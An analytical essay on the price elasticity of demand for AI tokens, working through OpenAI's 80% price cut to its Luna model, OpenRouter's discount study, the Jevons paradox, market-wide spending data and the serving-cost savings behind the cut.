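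This happens because a percentage depends on its starting point. A price can't fall by more than 100%, but usage can rise by any amount. Logarithms avoid the problem because they treat a tenfold rise and a fall to a tenth as changes of equal size: their natural logarithms (written "ln") are 2.30 and −2.30. The formula becomes:

elasticity = ln(new usage ÷ old usage) ÷ ln(old price ÷ new price)

This gives the same elasticity for a price cut and for its reversal, and it equals 1 exactly when total spending stays the same. After an 80% cut, spending stays the same if usage rises fivefold, and ln 5 ÷ ln 5 = 1. The simple formula would give an elasticity of 5 in that case.

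### What the tenfold rise implies

With Friar's figures, the formula gives

ln 10 ÷ ln 5 = 2.303 ÷ 1.609 ≈ 1.43

At that elasticity, each halving of the price multiplies usage by about 2.7. Customers would be buying ten times as many tokens at a fifth of the price, so their spending at list prices would double.

This calculation assumes that customers paid for ten times as many tokens, in an unchanged mix of input, cached input and output, but the mix could easily have changed. In one set of figures for Luna's busiest route on the gateway OpenRouter, customers paid only about 5% less than the list price for input. In another set from OpenRouter, they paid about $0.10 per million input tokens, half the list price, mostly because they reused more cached text. If customers had moved from the first pattern to the second while OpenAI cut the list price by 80%, the average price of input would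 have fallen by 89%, and ten times as many input tokens would have brought in only about 6% more money (own calculation).

A bigger problem is that the elasticity of 1.43 is right only if the price cut caused the whole rise in usage. Luna was new, so its usage would probably have grown without the cut, and the elasticity depends heavily on how much it would have grown.

| Growth without the cut | Growth due to the cut | Elasticity | Spending on Luna, compared with no cut |
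|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 1.43 | Double |
| 1.5 times | 6.7 times | 1.18 | Up 33% |
| 2 times | 5 times | 1.00 | The same |
| 3 times | 3.3 times | 0.75 | Down 33% |

*Own calculation from Friar's tenfold figure, at list prices.*

In every row, customers spend twice as much on Luna in September as they did in July. But if usage would have doubled anyway, spending would have risen just as much without the price cut. If usage would have tripled, OpenAI earned a third less from Luna than it would have at the old price. Determining whether the elasticity was above or below 1 therefore requires an estimate of how much usage would have grown without the cut.

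### OpenRouter's discount study

OpenRouter has data that come closer to an experiment. It knows how many tokens each model handled each day and what customers paid, and it can compare Luna with Sol, whose price didn't change at first. It published the results in August 2026 in a blog post, OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. (The Jevons paradox is the case in which using a resource more efficiently raises its total consumption.)

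The study also covers a 50% discount on Luna and Terra for customers who bought them through OpenRouter. The discount began on 27 July and continued on top of the lower list prices that OpenAI introduced on 30 July. Luna then cost these customers 90% less than at launch, and Terra 60% less. The discount ended on 14 August, but the lower list prices stayed.

| Period | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
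| 8–26 July | $1.00 / $6.00 | $2.50 / $15.00 | $5.00 / $30.00 |
| 27–29 July | $0.50 / $3.00 | $1.25 / $7.50 | $5.00 / $30.00 |
| 30 July–14 August | $0.10 / $0.60 | $1.00 / $6.00 | $5.00 / $30.00 |
| 15–20 August | $0.20 / $1.20 | $2.00 / $12.00 | $5.00 / $30.00, halved from 17 August |

*Prices on OpenRouter per million input and output tokens, worked out from the list prices and discounts.*

OpenRouter compared average daily tokens during the 19 days of the discount with the average for 8 to 26 July. Luna's tokens rose 13.8-fold and Terra's 5.6-fold. Sol's rose only 1.11-fold, from 71.2 billion a day to 79.1 billion. When OpenRouter announced the study on X on 28 August, it attributed the 13.8-fold increase to "Terra and Luna" together, but it said in a later post that the figure was for Luna alone.

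The elasticities follow from the same formula:

Luna: ln 13.8 ÷ ln 10 = 2.625 ÷ 2.303 ≈ 1.1

Terra: ln 5.6 ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.723 ÷ 0.916 ≈ 1.9

| Model | Fall in price | Daily tokens | Elasticity | Daily spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | 1.1 | Up 38% |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | 1.9 | Up 124% |
| Sol | None | 1.11 times | Not applicable | Up 11% |

*Own calculation from OpenRouter's token counts, assuming an unchanged mix of tokens.*

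Customers used almost 14 times as many Luna tokens but spent only 38% more on them. If Luna's usage on OpenRouter would have grown by 38% without the discount, the elasticity would be exactly 1 and the discount would not have increased spending.

These estimates need three small corrections, which partly cancel out. If Luna and Terra would have grown by 11% anyway, as Sol did, their elasticities fall to about 1.09 and 1.77. The discount period also includes three days when Luna cost half its launch price instead of a tenth. Allowing for those days, and assuming the same elasticity throughout, raises the original estimates to about 1.2 for Luna and just over 1.9 for Terra. Finally, the July baseline starts on 8 July, a day before the models went on general sale. If OpenRouter counted that day as zero, the baseline average is about 5% too low, and Luna's true increase was closer to 13-fold.

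#### Is Sol a fair comparison?

The adjustment for Sol deserves more suspicion than the other two. Sol went on sale the same day as Luna, so its usage should reflect some of the growth that comes from being new, as well as any publicity the GPT-5.6 family was getting. But as Woolf (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Sol was the direct successor to GPT-5.5 and cost the same, so existing customers could move to it as soon as it came out. Luna cost about five times as much as GPT-5.4 nano, and OpenAI had to find customers for whom the higher price was worthwhile. Luna's usage might well have started more slowly and grown for longer as a result.

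Sol's growth could also be too low a baseline because Luna's discount affected it. Users who moved routine work from Sol to a Luna model that had become 50 times cheaper would have lowered Sol's token count and raised Luna's. Without the discounts, Sol might have grown by more than 11%.

Still, Sol's growth gives one estimate of how much Luna's usage would have grown without the cut, which is missing from Friar's case. The two 19-day periods are 19 days apart, so growth of 11% between them works out at about 25% over the 40 days between the cut and Friar's talk. If Luna would also have grown by 25%, the cut multiplied usage by eight, and the elasticity was ln 8 ÷ ln 5, or about 1.3 (own calculation). For the elasticity to be below 1, Luna would have had to grow several times as fast as Sol without the cut, which is possible for a cheap new model, though not the most natural guess.

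#### Why Terra's elasticity looks higher

Terra's elasticity was much higher than Luna's, which is surprising because OpenAI designed Luna for the work where cost matters most. One reason may be the size of the cuts. During most of the discount, Terra cost $1 for input and $6 for output, the same as Luna had cost in July, so anyone who had been willing to pay Luna's launch price could get a better model for the same money. Luna's price fell much further, and the last part of a very deep cut may raise usage less. A customer who already finds $0.20 per million tokens negligible has little reason to use more at $0.10.

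OpenAI also cut both prices at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of either cut. Usage of Terra grew even though Luna had become far cheaper relative to it. If OpenAI had cut only Terra's price, usage of Terra would presumably have grown more, since fewer customers would have had a reason to choose Luna. Luna would presumably also have grown more if only its price had been cut, though the difference would probably have been smaller. On the other hand, discounting both models draws attention to both, and customers who come to try one may also try the other.

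The two models together also handled only 0.7% of OpenRouter's tokens before the discount, so a few large customers could have caused a large proportional increase in usage. An elasticity of 1.9 fairly describes what happened to Terra in those weeks, but I wouldn't use it to predict the effect of the next price cut.

### What happened when the discount ended

From 15 August, Luna and Terra cost twice as much on OpenRouter as they had the day before. If the elasticities above were right and nothing else had changed, usage should have fallen by more than half. Instead, the combined daily volume of the two models over the next six days averaged 1.38 times its level during the discount. (It is a coincidence that Luna's spending rose by the same factor during the discount.)

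The formula gives these figures an elasticity with the wrong sign, as if customers had bought more because the price had doubled. Something other than price was driving usage in those six days. OpenRouter attributed the higher volume "mostly" to "a few whales", meaning very large users.

Its count of customers fits that explanation. More than 100,000 customers used Terra or Luna during the discount. About 32% of them used either model again in the following six days, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. If 100 customers had each used one unit a day during the discount, those shares would mean that 68 stopped and 18 continued at or above their earlier pace. If the other 14 continued at half their earlier pace, the 18 would have to average 7.3 units each for the total to reach 138 (own calculation). Actual customers vary enormously in size, so some of the 18% were probably much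 larger than average to begin with. Customers who first arrived after 14 August could also have added to the total, since the volume figure isn't limited to discount users.

So most customers left, or at least paused, while total usage rose. Both facts are relevant to elasticity, but they describe different customers. Tens of thousands of small users may have tried the model because it was on sale and then lost interest, with little effect on the number of tokens. A handful of companies with large workloads determine the total, and they may take weeks to test a model before using it heavily. If some of them began testing when the price fell on 30 July and moved their work over in mid-August, the later growth was a delayed response to OpenAI's cut, and the 19-day figures understate the elasticity. But if they came for unrelated reasons, such as launching a product, the later growth isn't evidence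 of how demand responded to price.

The retention figures also have problems. OpenRouter had only six days of follow-up after a 19-day discount, as it acknowledged. A customer with a one-in-seven chance of using Luna on any given day has a 40% chance of not using it at all over six days (own calculation). OpenRouter would count that customer as lost, although nothing had changed. This makes the 32% retention figure too low. But OpenRouter also excluded accounts it classified as "churned", a term it didn't define. If these were customers who had stopped using the service, excluding them makes retention look better than it was. It may also have lowered the July baseline and so exaggerated the growth.

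OpenAI's list-price cuts remained in place after the 50% discount expired, so customers who continued with Luna were still paying 80% less than in July. It's therefore also a little misleading to say that the customers who stayed kept using the models after the discounts expired.

#### Sol's own discount

The comparison with Sol also becomes unreliable in this period, because a 50% discount on Sol began on 17 August at OpenRouter and at Vercel, a web infrastructure company that runs a rival gateway. *GPT-5.6 Sol is 50% off on AI Gateway for the next month* (Zheng, 2026) gives Vercel's new prices as $2.50 for input and $15 for output, until 18 September. Vercel's discount applied only to requests billed through its gateway, so customers who connected their own OpenAI accounts did not receive it. OpenRouter therefore treats Sol as a valid comparison only up to 16 August, which leaves only two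 days of the follow-up period when Sol was not discounted.

Sol's usage had been fairly flat for weeks while its price stayed the same, then jumped as soon as its discount began. That timing makes it harder to dismiss the growth of Luna and Terra as the ordinary growth of new models. OpenRouter gives no multiple for Sol's jump, so we can't calculate an elasticity.

At half price, Sol also cost only 25% more than Terra, which had gone back up to $2 and $12. Many customers who wanted a stronger model would have found Sol the better deal, which should have reduced Terra's usage. The combined volume of Terra and Luna still rose. Sol's discount may even have helped Luna by attracting customers who plan a job with Sol and hand the routine steps to Luna, but OpenRouter's figures can't show whether anyone did this.

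OpenRouter could have made the follow-up period much more informative by publishing Luna's volume separately from Terra's, with and without its largest customers. By then, the two models together were handling between 8 and 19 times their July volume (own calculation; the limits come from applying the 1.38-fold rise to Terra's and Luna's separate multiples). A multiple for Luna alone would have been the nearest equivalent to Friar's tenfold figure, because Luna's price had settled at 80% below its launch level.

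### Switching and new use

Demand for one model can be highly elastic even if people aren't using much more AI overall, because they may be switching from other models. Switching is especially easy on a gateway. When many models are good enough for the job, as Woolf points out, customers have little reason to stay with any one of them.

OpenRouter concluded that Luna and Terra took most of their added share from other developers' models. The two models' combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% before the discount to 7.8% during it, a gain of 7.1 percentage points. Other developers' models lost 5.3 points, which is the study's "roughly three quarters" of the gain, and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9. The losses add up to slightly more than the gain because of rounding.

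That arithmetic is correct, but a company can lose share without losing any business. Suppose OpenRouter handled 100 tokens a day in July, of which competitors handled 92.9. If Luna and Terra then gained eight tokens a day of new work and nothing else changed, the competitors' share would drop from 92.9% to 86%, although they would still be handling the same number of tokens. This drop, which involves no switching, is larger than the one OpenRouter observed.

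Most of the main competitors handled more tokens during the discount than before it. OpenRouter says that token volume for models from outside OpenAI "rose gently" overall, with Anthropic's as an exception. OpenAI's share of tokens went from 7.1% to 12.4%, a factor of 1.75, while its volume "nearly doubled". If that means a factor of about 1.95, OpenRouter's total must have grown by about 12%.

| Models | 8–26 July | 27 July–14 August | Change |
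|---|---|---|---|
| Luna and Terra | 0.7 | 8.7 | +8.0 |
| OpenAI's other models | 6.4 | 5.2 | −1.2 |
| Competitors' models | 92.9 | 98.1 | +5.2 |
| All models | 100 | 112 | +12 |

*Daily tokens, with OpenRouter's July total set to 100. Own estimate from OpenRouter's shares, assuming total growth of 12%.*

The table shows a larger drop for OpenAI's other models than the slight one OpenRouter describes, so it is only a rough guide. But competitors would have gained tokens if total growth was above about 6%.

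How much Luna and Terra took from competitors depends on how fast those competitors would otherwise have grown. If they would have grown by 11%, as Sol did, they would have reached 103.1. They fell five short of that, so about five of the eight tokens Luna and Terra gained would have come from them. If they would have grown by only 5% or 6% anyway, they lost nothing, and most of the eight tokens were new. OpenRouter's data are consistent with either case. In its thread on X, OpenRouter described the bulk of the increase as "net new tokens" together with share taken from competitors, without separating the two, which is more careful than the study's account.

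Anthropic is the developer most likely to have lost usage to Luna. Its volume didn't grow over the period, even though it released a new model, Claude Opus 5, three days before the discount began. The Chinese developers don't seem to have lost much. According to TechNode, DeepSeek's V4 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter in the first week of the discount, with 7.22 trillion tokens, and Chinese models took the top four places. V4 Flash was handling about a trillion tokens a day, 13 times as much as Sol (own calculation), so it could have lost some work to Luna with little visible change in its total.

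New use is easier to recognize in particular cases, such as Replit's Free Mode, than in total token counts, which combine jobs that nobody would have run at the old price with jobs that moved to Luna from elsewhere.

#### Switching between sellers

Some customers may have moved their existing Luna usage from OpenAI's API to OpenRouter, where the model cost half as much during the discount. OpenRouter would record this as growth, but for OpenAI it would be the same usage at a lower price.

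OpenRouter's study can't detect these customers because it covers only traffic through OpenRouter. They would be most likely to leave when the discount ended. OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5% to 5.5% on top of model prices, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics*, so buying Luna directly was slightly cheaper again from 15 August. Some of the 68% of customers who disappeared from OpenRouter's count may therefore still have been using Luna elsewhere.

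This is a reason to think that 1.1 overstates how much OpenAI's customers respond when its price falls everywhere at once. The extra 50% discount gave customers a reason to change sellers, but the 80% list-price cut did not, because Amazon matched it the same day.

#### Crossing a rival's price

The amount of switching also depends on where a price cut starts and ends. If a model costs five times as much as an equally good rival, cutting its price to four times the rival's may attract hardly anyone, but matching the rival's price could attract many customers at once. Demand near the rival's price will look extremely elastic, even though the same customers would have ignored an earlier cut and might ignore a later one.

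The price cut may have taken Luna past such a point. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study of data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service, found that open-weight models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same ability. If that gap had applied to Luna in July, OpenAI's 80% cut would have left it at twice the price of an equivalent open model, and the extra discount would have made the two prices equal (own calculation). The study predates Luna, and its average across many models may not apply to Luna. But Woolf draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, on which Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek's V4 Pro at Luna's old price but did better at the new one.

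A single elasticity would then describe demand poorly. The figure of 1.1 would average a small response at some prices with a very large one near the rival's price. It couldn't be applied to another cut from Luna's new price, because most of the customers who were going to switch might already have done so.

### From OpenRouter's customers to OpenAI's

OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they have chosen a service designed mainly to make switching easy. A bank that has spent two months approving Luna, negotiated a contract and tested its software with the model probably won't respond as quickly to a lower price, or leave as quickly when a rival becomes cheaper. I expect OpenAI's direct customers to have a lower price elasticity than OpenRouter's in the first few weeks, though they might catch up later.

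OpenRouter is also a very small part of OpenAI's business. Sol's 79.1 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter would be less than 0.4% of the about 21.6 trillion that OpenAI's API was handling earlier in the year (own calculation). In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis said that OpenRouter and Vercel handle a tiny share of OpenAI's tokens but are the main public sources for estimates of market share, according to 杨's *GPT-5.6 Sol独家限时半价*. Discounting Sol only on those two gateways could therefore make OpenAI appear to be winning a lot of business from Anthropic, at little cost. This was only SemiAnalysis's interpretation, since neither OpenAI nor the gateways had explained the purpose of the discount. It is consistent with the offer, because OpenAI hadn't lowered Sol's price on its own API at that point.

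OpenRouter has an interest in the result too. Because its fee is a percentage of what customers spend, it earns more from a price cut only if the elasticity is above 1. A study showing that lower prices lead to much higher usage also helps it persuade developers to offer discounts through it. This doesn't mean the token counts are wrong, and OpenRouter published several details that weaken its headline, including the role of the largest users. But it led with a 13.8-fold rise in tokens and didn't give the rise in spending on Luna, which was probably around 40% or 50%.

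With those reservations, OpenRouter's estimate can serve as a check on Friar's. If all of Luna's customers had an elasticity of 1.14, the unrounded figure from the discount period, an 80% price cut would multiply usage by

5^1.14 ≈ 6.3

Spending on Luna would then rise by about a quarter (own calculation). For usage to rise tenfold rather than 6.3-fold, other causes would have had to raise it by a further 60% or so, which seems quite plausible for a new model over 40 days. If OpenAI's direct customers were less sensitive to price than OpenRouter's, other causes would have had to contribute more. At an elasticity of 0.9, for example, the cut would multiply usage by only 4.3 and reduce spending by about 15%. Usage could still have risen tenfold if other causes had raised it 2.3-fold.

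My best guess is that Luna's elasticity over these weeks was a little above 1, perhaps between 1 and 1.3. The cut would then have raised customers' spending on Luna modestly, by much less than the doubling that Friar's figures suggest at first sight. The evidence also fits an elasticity slightly below 1, especially if many of OpenRouter's new tokens came from customers who had previously bought Luna elsewhere.

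## Whether cheaper tokens raise total spending on AI

Even if customers spend more on Luna after its price cut, they may not spend more on AI overall, since some of Luna's added work moved from other models. Only new work adds to total usage, so demand across the whole market is normally less elastic than demand for a single model with close rivals.

The gap can be large. Suppose Luna and one bigger rival are the only models, and both charge $1 per million tokens. Luna handles 100 million tokens a month and the rival handles 900 million. Luna then cuts its price by 80%. Customers move 400 million tokens of work from the rival to Luna, and all of Luna's customers find enough new work to double their usage. Luna's total becomes (100 + 400) × 2 = 1,000 million tokens a month.

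| | Before | Only Luna cuts its price | Both cut their prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, million tokens | 100 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Rival, million tokens | 900 | 500 | 1,800 |
| Spending on Luna | $100 | $200 | $40 |
| Spending on the rival | $900 | $500 | $360 |
| Total spending | $1,000 | $700 | $400 |

*Own example. When both models cut their prices by 80%, nobody switches and all usage doubles.*

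When only Luna gets cheaper, its usage rises tenfold and spending on it doubles, as in Friar's figures, so its elasticity is 1.43. Total spending on AI still falls by 30%, because the work that moved to Luna costs much less there. When both models get cheaper, usage only doubles, so the elasticity for the whole market is ln 2 ÷ ln 5, or about 0.43. Customers have the same appetite for new work in both cases. To keep total spending at $1,000 after both cuts, they would have to find enough new work to raise usage fivefold.

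### The Jevons paradox

In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out that Britain's total coal consumption had risen as steam engines became more efficient, because steam power became cheaper and industry used so much more of it. This is called the Jevons paradox, and OpenRouter put it in the title of its study of the Luna and Terra discounts. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, also applied it to the discounts in a reply to OpenRouter.

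In AI, tokens correspond to steam power and computing to coal. If engineers halve the computing needed for each token, token use has to more than double before total computing rises and meets Jevons's condition.

According to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by the economist Mert Demirer and three colleagues, an efficiency gain in a competitive market raises customers' spending only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. The same condition applies to the cost of the resources they use, which equals their spending because the price equals the cost of production. Luna doesn't fit this model neatly, because OpenAI cut its price by far more than any saving in serving costs the company has published. Luna could therefore use much more computing even if customers spent no more on it.

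People often use "Jevons paradox" more loosely, for any large rise in usage after a price falls. But usage can rise much more than spending does. In OpenRouter's discount study, Luna's daily tokens rose 13.8-fold, while spending on Luna probably rose by only about 40% to 50%.

The difference matters to companies building data centers, since they have to repay investors in dollars. In September, Fortune (2026) put investment in AI computing at roughly 2% of GDP a year. This investment is based on the assumption that businesses will either pay more for smarter models or use so many tokens that the price hardly matters.

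*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) gives an example of how the second hope could fail. A bank has approved $2 million for reviewing contracts with AI, and its supplier cuts token prices to a tenth. The bank can now review ten times as many contracts, but the manager would find it hard to ask for a bigger budget on the grounds that the product had become cheaper. The supplier can truthfully report a tenfold rise in usage while its revenue stays the same. A fixed budget gives an elasticity of exactly 1.

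### A study of competing hosts

The Demirer study is the most careful attempt so far to measure how AI customers respond to price. This is hard to measure mainly because better models usually cost more and also attract more users. In a direct comparison of expensive and cheap models, customers seem not to mind high prices, when they are actually paying for quality.

The economists compared companies that host the same open-weight model on OpenRouter. Because the model is the same, a difference in usage is more likely to come from the price. They used 32,539 daily observations and tried three versions of the calculation.

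| What the calculation holds constant | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 |
| Each model's popularity on each day, and each host's lasting advantages for that model | 1.11 |

*All three versions also adjust for speed, delay and the length of text a host accepts.*

The 1.11 in the last row is the paper's preferred estimate. By this estimate, a host that cuts its price by 10% relative to its competitors serves about 12% more tokens (own calculation).

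An elasticity of 1.11 is just high enough for a price cut to raise spending, but the estimate includes customers who switch between hosts of the same model. If every host cut its price by 10%, none would gain customers this way. The economists didn't measure the elasticity of the whole market directly, but they therefore expect it to be substantially smaller than 1.11. That would put it below 1 and rule out the Jevons paradox in the short run.

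Their estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.22, so the 95% range runs from about 0.7 to 1.5 (own calculation). OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many customers, partly by price, so some of the measured response is automatic. That would make people seem more sensitive to price than they are.

The host-level data run from April to early December 2025, ending seven months before Luna's release. They cover no closed models, because hosts of a closed model nearly always charge the same price. The elasticities come only from OpenRouter data. The economists also had Microsoft Azure data for July 2023 to June 2025, but used them for other questions, such as how many models each company uses.

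The study's greatest limitation is its time scale. Daily price differences between hosts can show whether customers switch this week, but not whether a company will design a new product after a year of falling prices. The economists say Jevons effects may well appear over longer periods. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, expects them to. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he predicts that the vast majority of future tokens will go to work people don't do today, such as reviewing contracts that nobody would otherwise have read. His forecast isn't backed by data, but it describes the kind of demand that a study of daily prices would miss.

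The same study has some evidence that cheap models create new use. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, in February 2025, OpenRouter's total usage grew roughly in line with the new model's, and usage of the other leading models fell little. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet later that month, almost all of its usage replaced usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Luna resembles Gemini 2.0 Flash more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But usage was growing quickly anyway, and one large customer arriving in the same week could have produced a similar pattern.

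### OpenRouter's totals for 2026

OpenRouter analyzed whether the Jevons paradox was holding as token prices fell rapidly in 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, paid token use rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold. The average price per token fell by 83%.

On these figures alone, the paradox was holding easily. The logarithmic formula gives

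ln 44 ÷ ln (44 ÷ 7.6) = 3.784 ÷ 1.756 ≈ 2.2

But most of the growth in spending came early. OpenRouter's elasticity measure fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth (up to 16 November). In the latest four weeks, token use was 39% higher than in the previous four, while spending growth rounded to zero.

The measure appears to divide the growth in tokens by the fall in the average price, both in logarithms. EconoTimes explains that a reading of 1 means spending stays the same, which is true of the logarithmic formula but not of simple percentages. In those last four weeks, the average price must have fallen by about 28%. Dividing the 39% growth in tokens by that 28% would give about 1.4, whereas the logarithmic formula gives 1 (own calculation).

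A measure built this way attributes all growth in usage to falling prices, whatever caused it. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.8, and usage grows by 50% a quarter for reasons unrelated to price. The measure gives about 4.6 in a quarter when prices fall by 10%, and about 1.4 in a quarter when they fall by half (own calculation). Customers respond to price in the same way in both quarters, but the first figure is higher because the unrelated growth is attributed to a smaller price change.

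Something like this probably happened in 2026. The research firm YipitData, which tracks OpenRouter and large companies' cloud accounts, found that effective API prices fell by only 6% from the start of the year to the end of May. OpenRouter's 5.5 for the second quarter is therefore poor evidence that customers were very sensitive to price, and the fall to 1.2 doesn't prove that they became less sensitive.

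The finding that spending stalled is firmer because it doesn't depend on an elasticity estimate. The investor Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, used OpenRouter's data to argue that token spending was flatlining, which is right for that gateway. But Kedrosky also wrote that the elasticity was falling closer to zero, whereas in OpenRouter's data it was approaching 1. At an elasticity of zero, a 28% fall in price would have reduced spending by 28%.

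OpenRouter's totals leave out subscriptions, free models, direct purchases from developers, and requests that customers send through OpenRouter with their own API keys. Some of the 7.6-fold rise must be spending that new customers moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere, and the stall could partly reflect large customers leaving to buy directly from developers.

Data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, show a similar gap between tokens and spending. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that token use among Ramp's customers rose 11.1-fold while their spending rose 4.7-fold. The price per token therefore fell to about 42% of its old level (4.7 ÷ 11.1), which gives an elasticity of about 2.8 (own calculation). Tunguz, a venture capitalist, puts the elasticity at 4.3, which would be correct if the price had fallen by 43%. The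 estimate of 2.8 has the same weakness as OpenRouter's measure, because it attributes all growth in token use to price. Ramp's data also miss many direct contracts and purchases through cloud marketplaces.

### Cheaper models instead of lower prices

An average price can fall by 83% without developers cutting their prices by nearly that much. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) tracked 421 paid models on OpenRouter daily from 22 August to 19 November, and 76% of them kept the same list price throughout. Only 6% of the closed models changed price. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) counted 129 price cuts and 123 increases that month.

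These counts give a rarely used model the same weight as a popular one, so a few price cuts to popular models could still have mattered. But most of the autumn decline more likely came from customers moving to cheaper models. Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, that Chinese open-weight models went from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March to more than half by the summer. OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as a result.

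Economists normally measure elasticity from how buyers react when a seller changes a price. Here the customers changed the average price themselves. For example, a company that spends $1,000 a month on one job could move it to a model that costs a tenth as much, then add nine more jobs of the same size. Its token use would rise tenfold, its average price would fall by 90% and it would still spend $1,000. The measured elasticity would be 1, although no developer had cut a price.

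This was a change from 2025. The Demirer study found that the average price customers paid on OpenRouter stayed fairly steady that year, at about $1 per million input tokens, even though any given level of ability was becoming far cheaper. Customers were using the savings to buy better models. In 2026, many of them seem to have decided that a cheaper model was good enough for at least some of their work.

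The average price per token on Vercel's gateway also fell in August, the first full month of Luna's lower price. It dropped by 23.2%, the third monthly fall in a row (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Vercel's customers would have had to use about 30% more tokens to spend as much as in July (own calculation). Luna's price cut must have contributed to the fall, but the growth of open-weight models was probably a bigger cause. They handled 56% of the gateway's tokens in August, up from 13% in April.

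The average drop was also larger than what a typical customer experienced. Kitson reports that among larger teams, those that passed 10 million tokens in both July and August, the median cost per token dropped by only 7.6%. Much of the 23.2% must have come from new customers, or from a minority of teams that moved a lot of work to cheap models.

Open-weight models accounted for only 14% of spending on Vercel's gateway in August, so a token from a closed model cost about eight times as much on average as one from an open-weight model (own calculation). The split is similar among OpenAI's own models. From 4 to 16 September, Luna and the even smaller Nano models handled more than twice as many tokens as Sol and the new top model, GPT-6 Astra, but customers spent only a ninth as much on them. A cheap model's usage can therefore grow a lot without changing total spending much.

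### Why companies' bills rise while token prices fall

Many companies' AI bills grew in 2026 even though token prices were falling. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, according to an index from the data company Silicon Data, while the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this the Jevons paradox in action. He said companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents, automating more work and generating more code.

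A company's AI bill is the number of tasks it runs, times the average number of tokens per task, times the average price per token. If the price halves while each task uses six times as many tokens and the company runs 50% more tasks, the bill rises to 4.5 times its old level (own calculation).

Agents are the main reason a task can need so many more tokens. In tests by Bai and colleagues, an average agent task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. Even after an 80% price cut, a company that replaced such a chat with an agent task would pay about 240 times as much, assuming the same mix of tokens (own calculation), though it would presumably get far more work done for the money.

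Reasoning also adds to token use, and customers can control how much of it they buy. Dubach notes that Claude Opus 5.5, a leading Anthropic model, used 218 million output tokens on a standard set of tests at its highest effort setting, costing about $10 per task. At its lowest setting, it used about a tenth as many tokens. Two customers who pay the same price per token for the same model can therefore have very different costs per task.

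Some customers also choose models that cost more per token. The price of a fixed level of ability has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, according to MIT research that Dubach cites, but the cost of running the best models on tests has been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The best models are larger and reason for longer, and developers charge more for some of them. Tunguz points out in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic priced its Fable 5 model at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus 5. A company that sorts its support tickets with Luna and writes its software with Fable 5 could pay less for the sorting and still spend more in total.

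Rising bills support the Jevons paradox only to the extent that lower prices caused the extra use. Slok assumes they did. But a company might run more agents because they have become useful enough, and it might have done so even at last year's prices.

Anthropic's revenue rose 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the first of Tunguz's two articles. The company's quarterly sales growth jumped from 48% to 132% after Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the cost per task in November 2025, which Tunguz takes as a sign of an elasticity well above 1. He could be right, and the gateway and Ramp data don't include much of that revenue because it comes through cloud marketplaces and direct contracts. But Opus 4.5 was also more capable than its predecessor, so some customers were probably paying for work that no earlier model could have done.

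## Whether the cut can pay for itself

A price cut can raise customers' spending on Luna and still lower OpenAI's profit, because every extra token costs something to serve. At list prices, ten times the usage at a fifth of the price brings in twice the revenue, but OpenAI has to do ten times the work. Whether the cut raises profit depends on Luna's serving cost, which OpenAI hasn't published. It has explained how it made the GPT-5.6 family cheaper to run and given figures for two of the savings.

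### Where the savings came from

The larger published saving came from kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. A badly written kernel leaves the chip idle while data is moved or other chips finish their work. A better kernel can often perform two consecutive operations and keep the intermediate result on the chip instead of writing it to memory and reading it back. In its engineering post of 29 July, OpenAI said that Sol had looked for work that could be done in advance, skipped or run in parallel, then rewritten the production kernels on its own. These rewrites and Sol's other kernel improvements lowered the total cost of serving by 20%.

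The other figure is for speculative decoding, a way to get more than one token from each pass through the model. A much smaller "draft" model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks the guesses in a single pass. If the first three guesses are right, the main model has produced at least three tokens in about the time it normally takes to produce one.

The gain depends on how often the main model accepts the guesses. Suppose the draft model proposes four tokens at a time and each has the same chance *a* of being right. The main model keeps guesses up to the first mistake and always adds one token of its own, so the average number of tokens per pass is

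1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴

If *a* is 70%, that comes to 2.77 tokens. If *a* is 77.5%, it comes to 3.20, about 15% more. This is my own example, and it ignores the compute needed to run the draft model. OpenAI reported a gain of just over 15%. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model, supervised the training and intervened when hardware failed.

OpenAI gave no figures for the rest. Its routing software picks a data center for each request based on location, spare capacity and chip type, then picks a copy of the model based on how busy it is and whether it has already cached the request's opening text. Sol found imbalances that engineers had missed, and OpenAI said these changes alone "dramatically reduced" serving costs. Sol also tuned the settings for different kinds of work, since a long document with a short answer strains the hardware differently from a short question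 with a long answer. Engineers had relied on rules of thumb because there were too many combinations to test.

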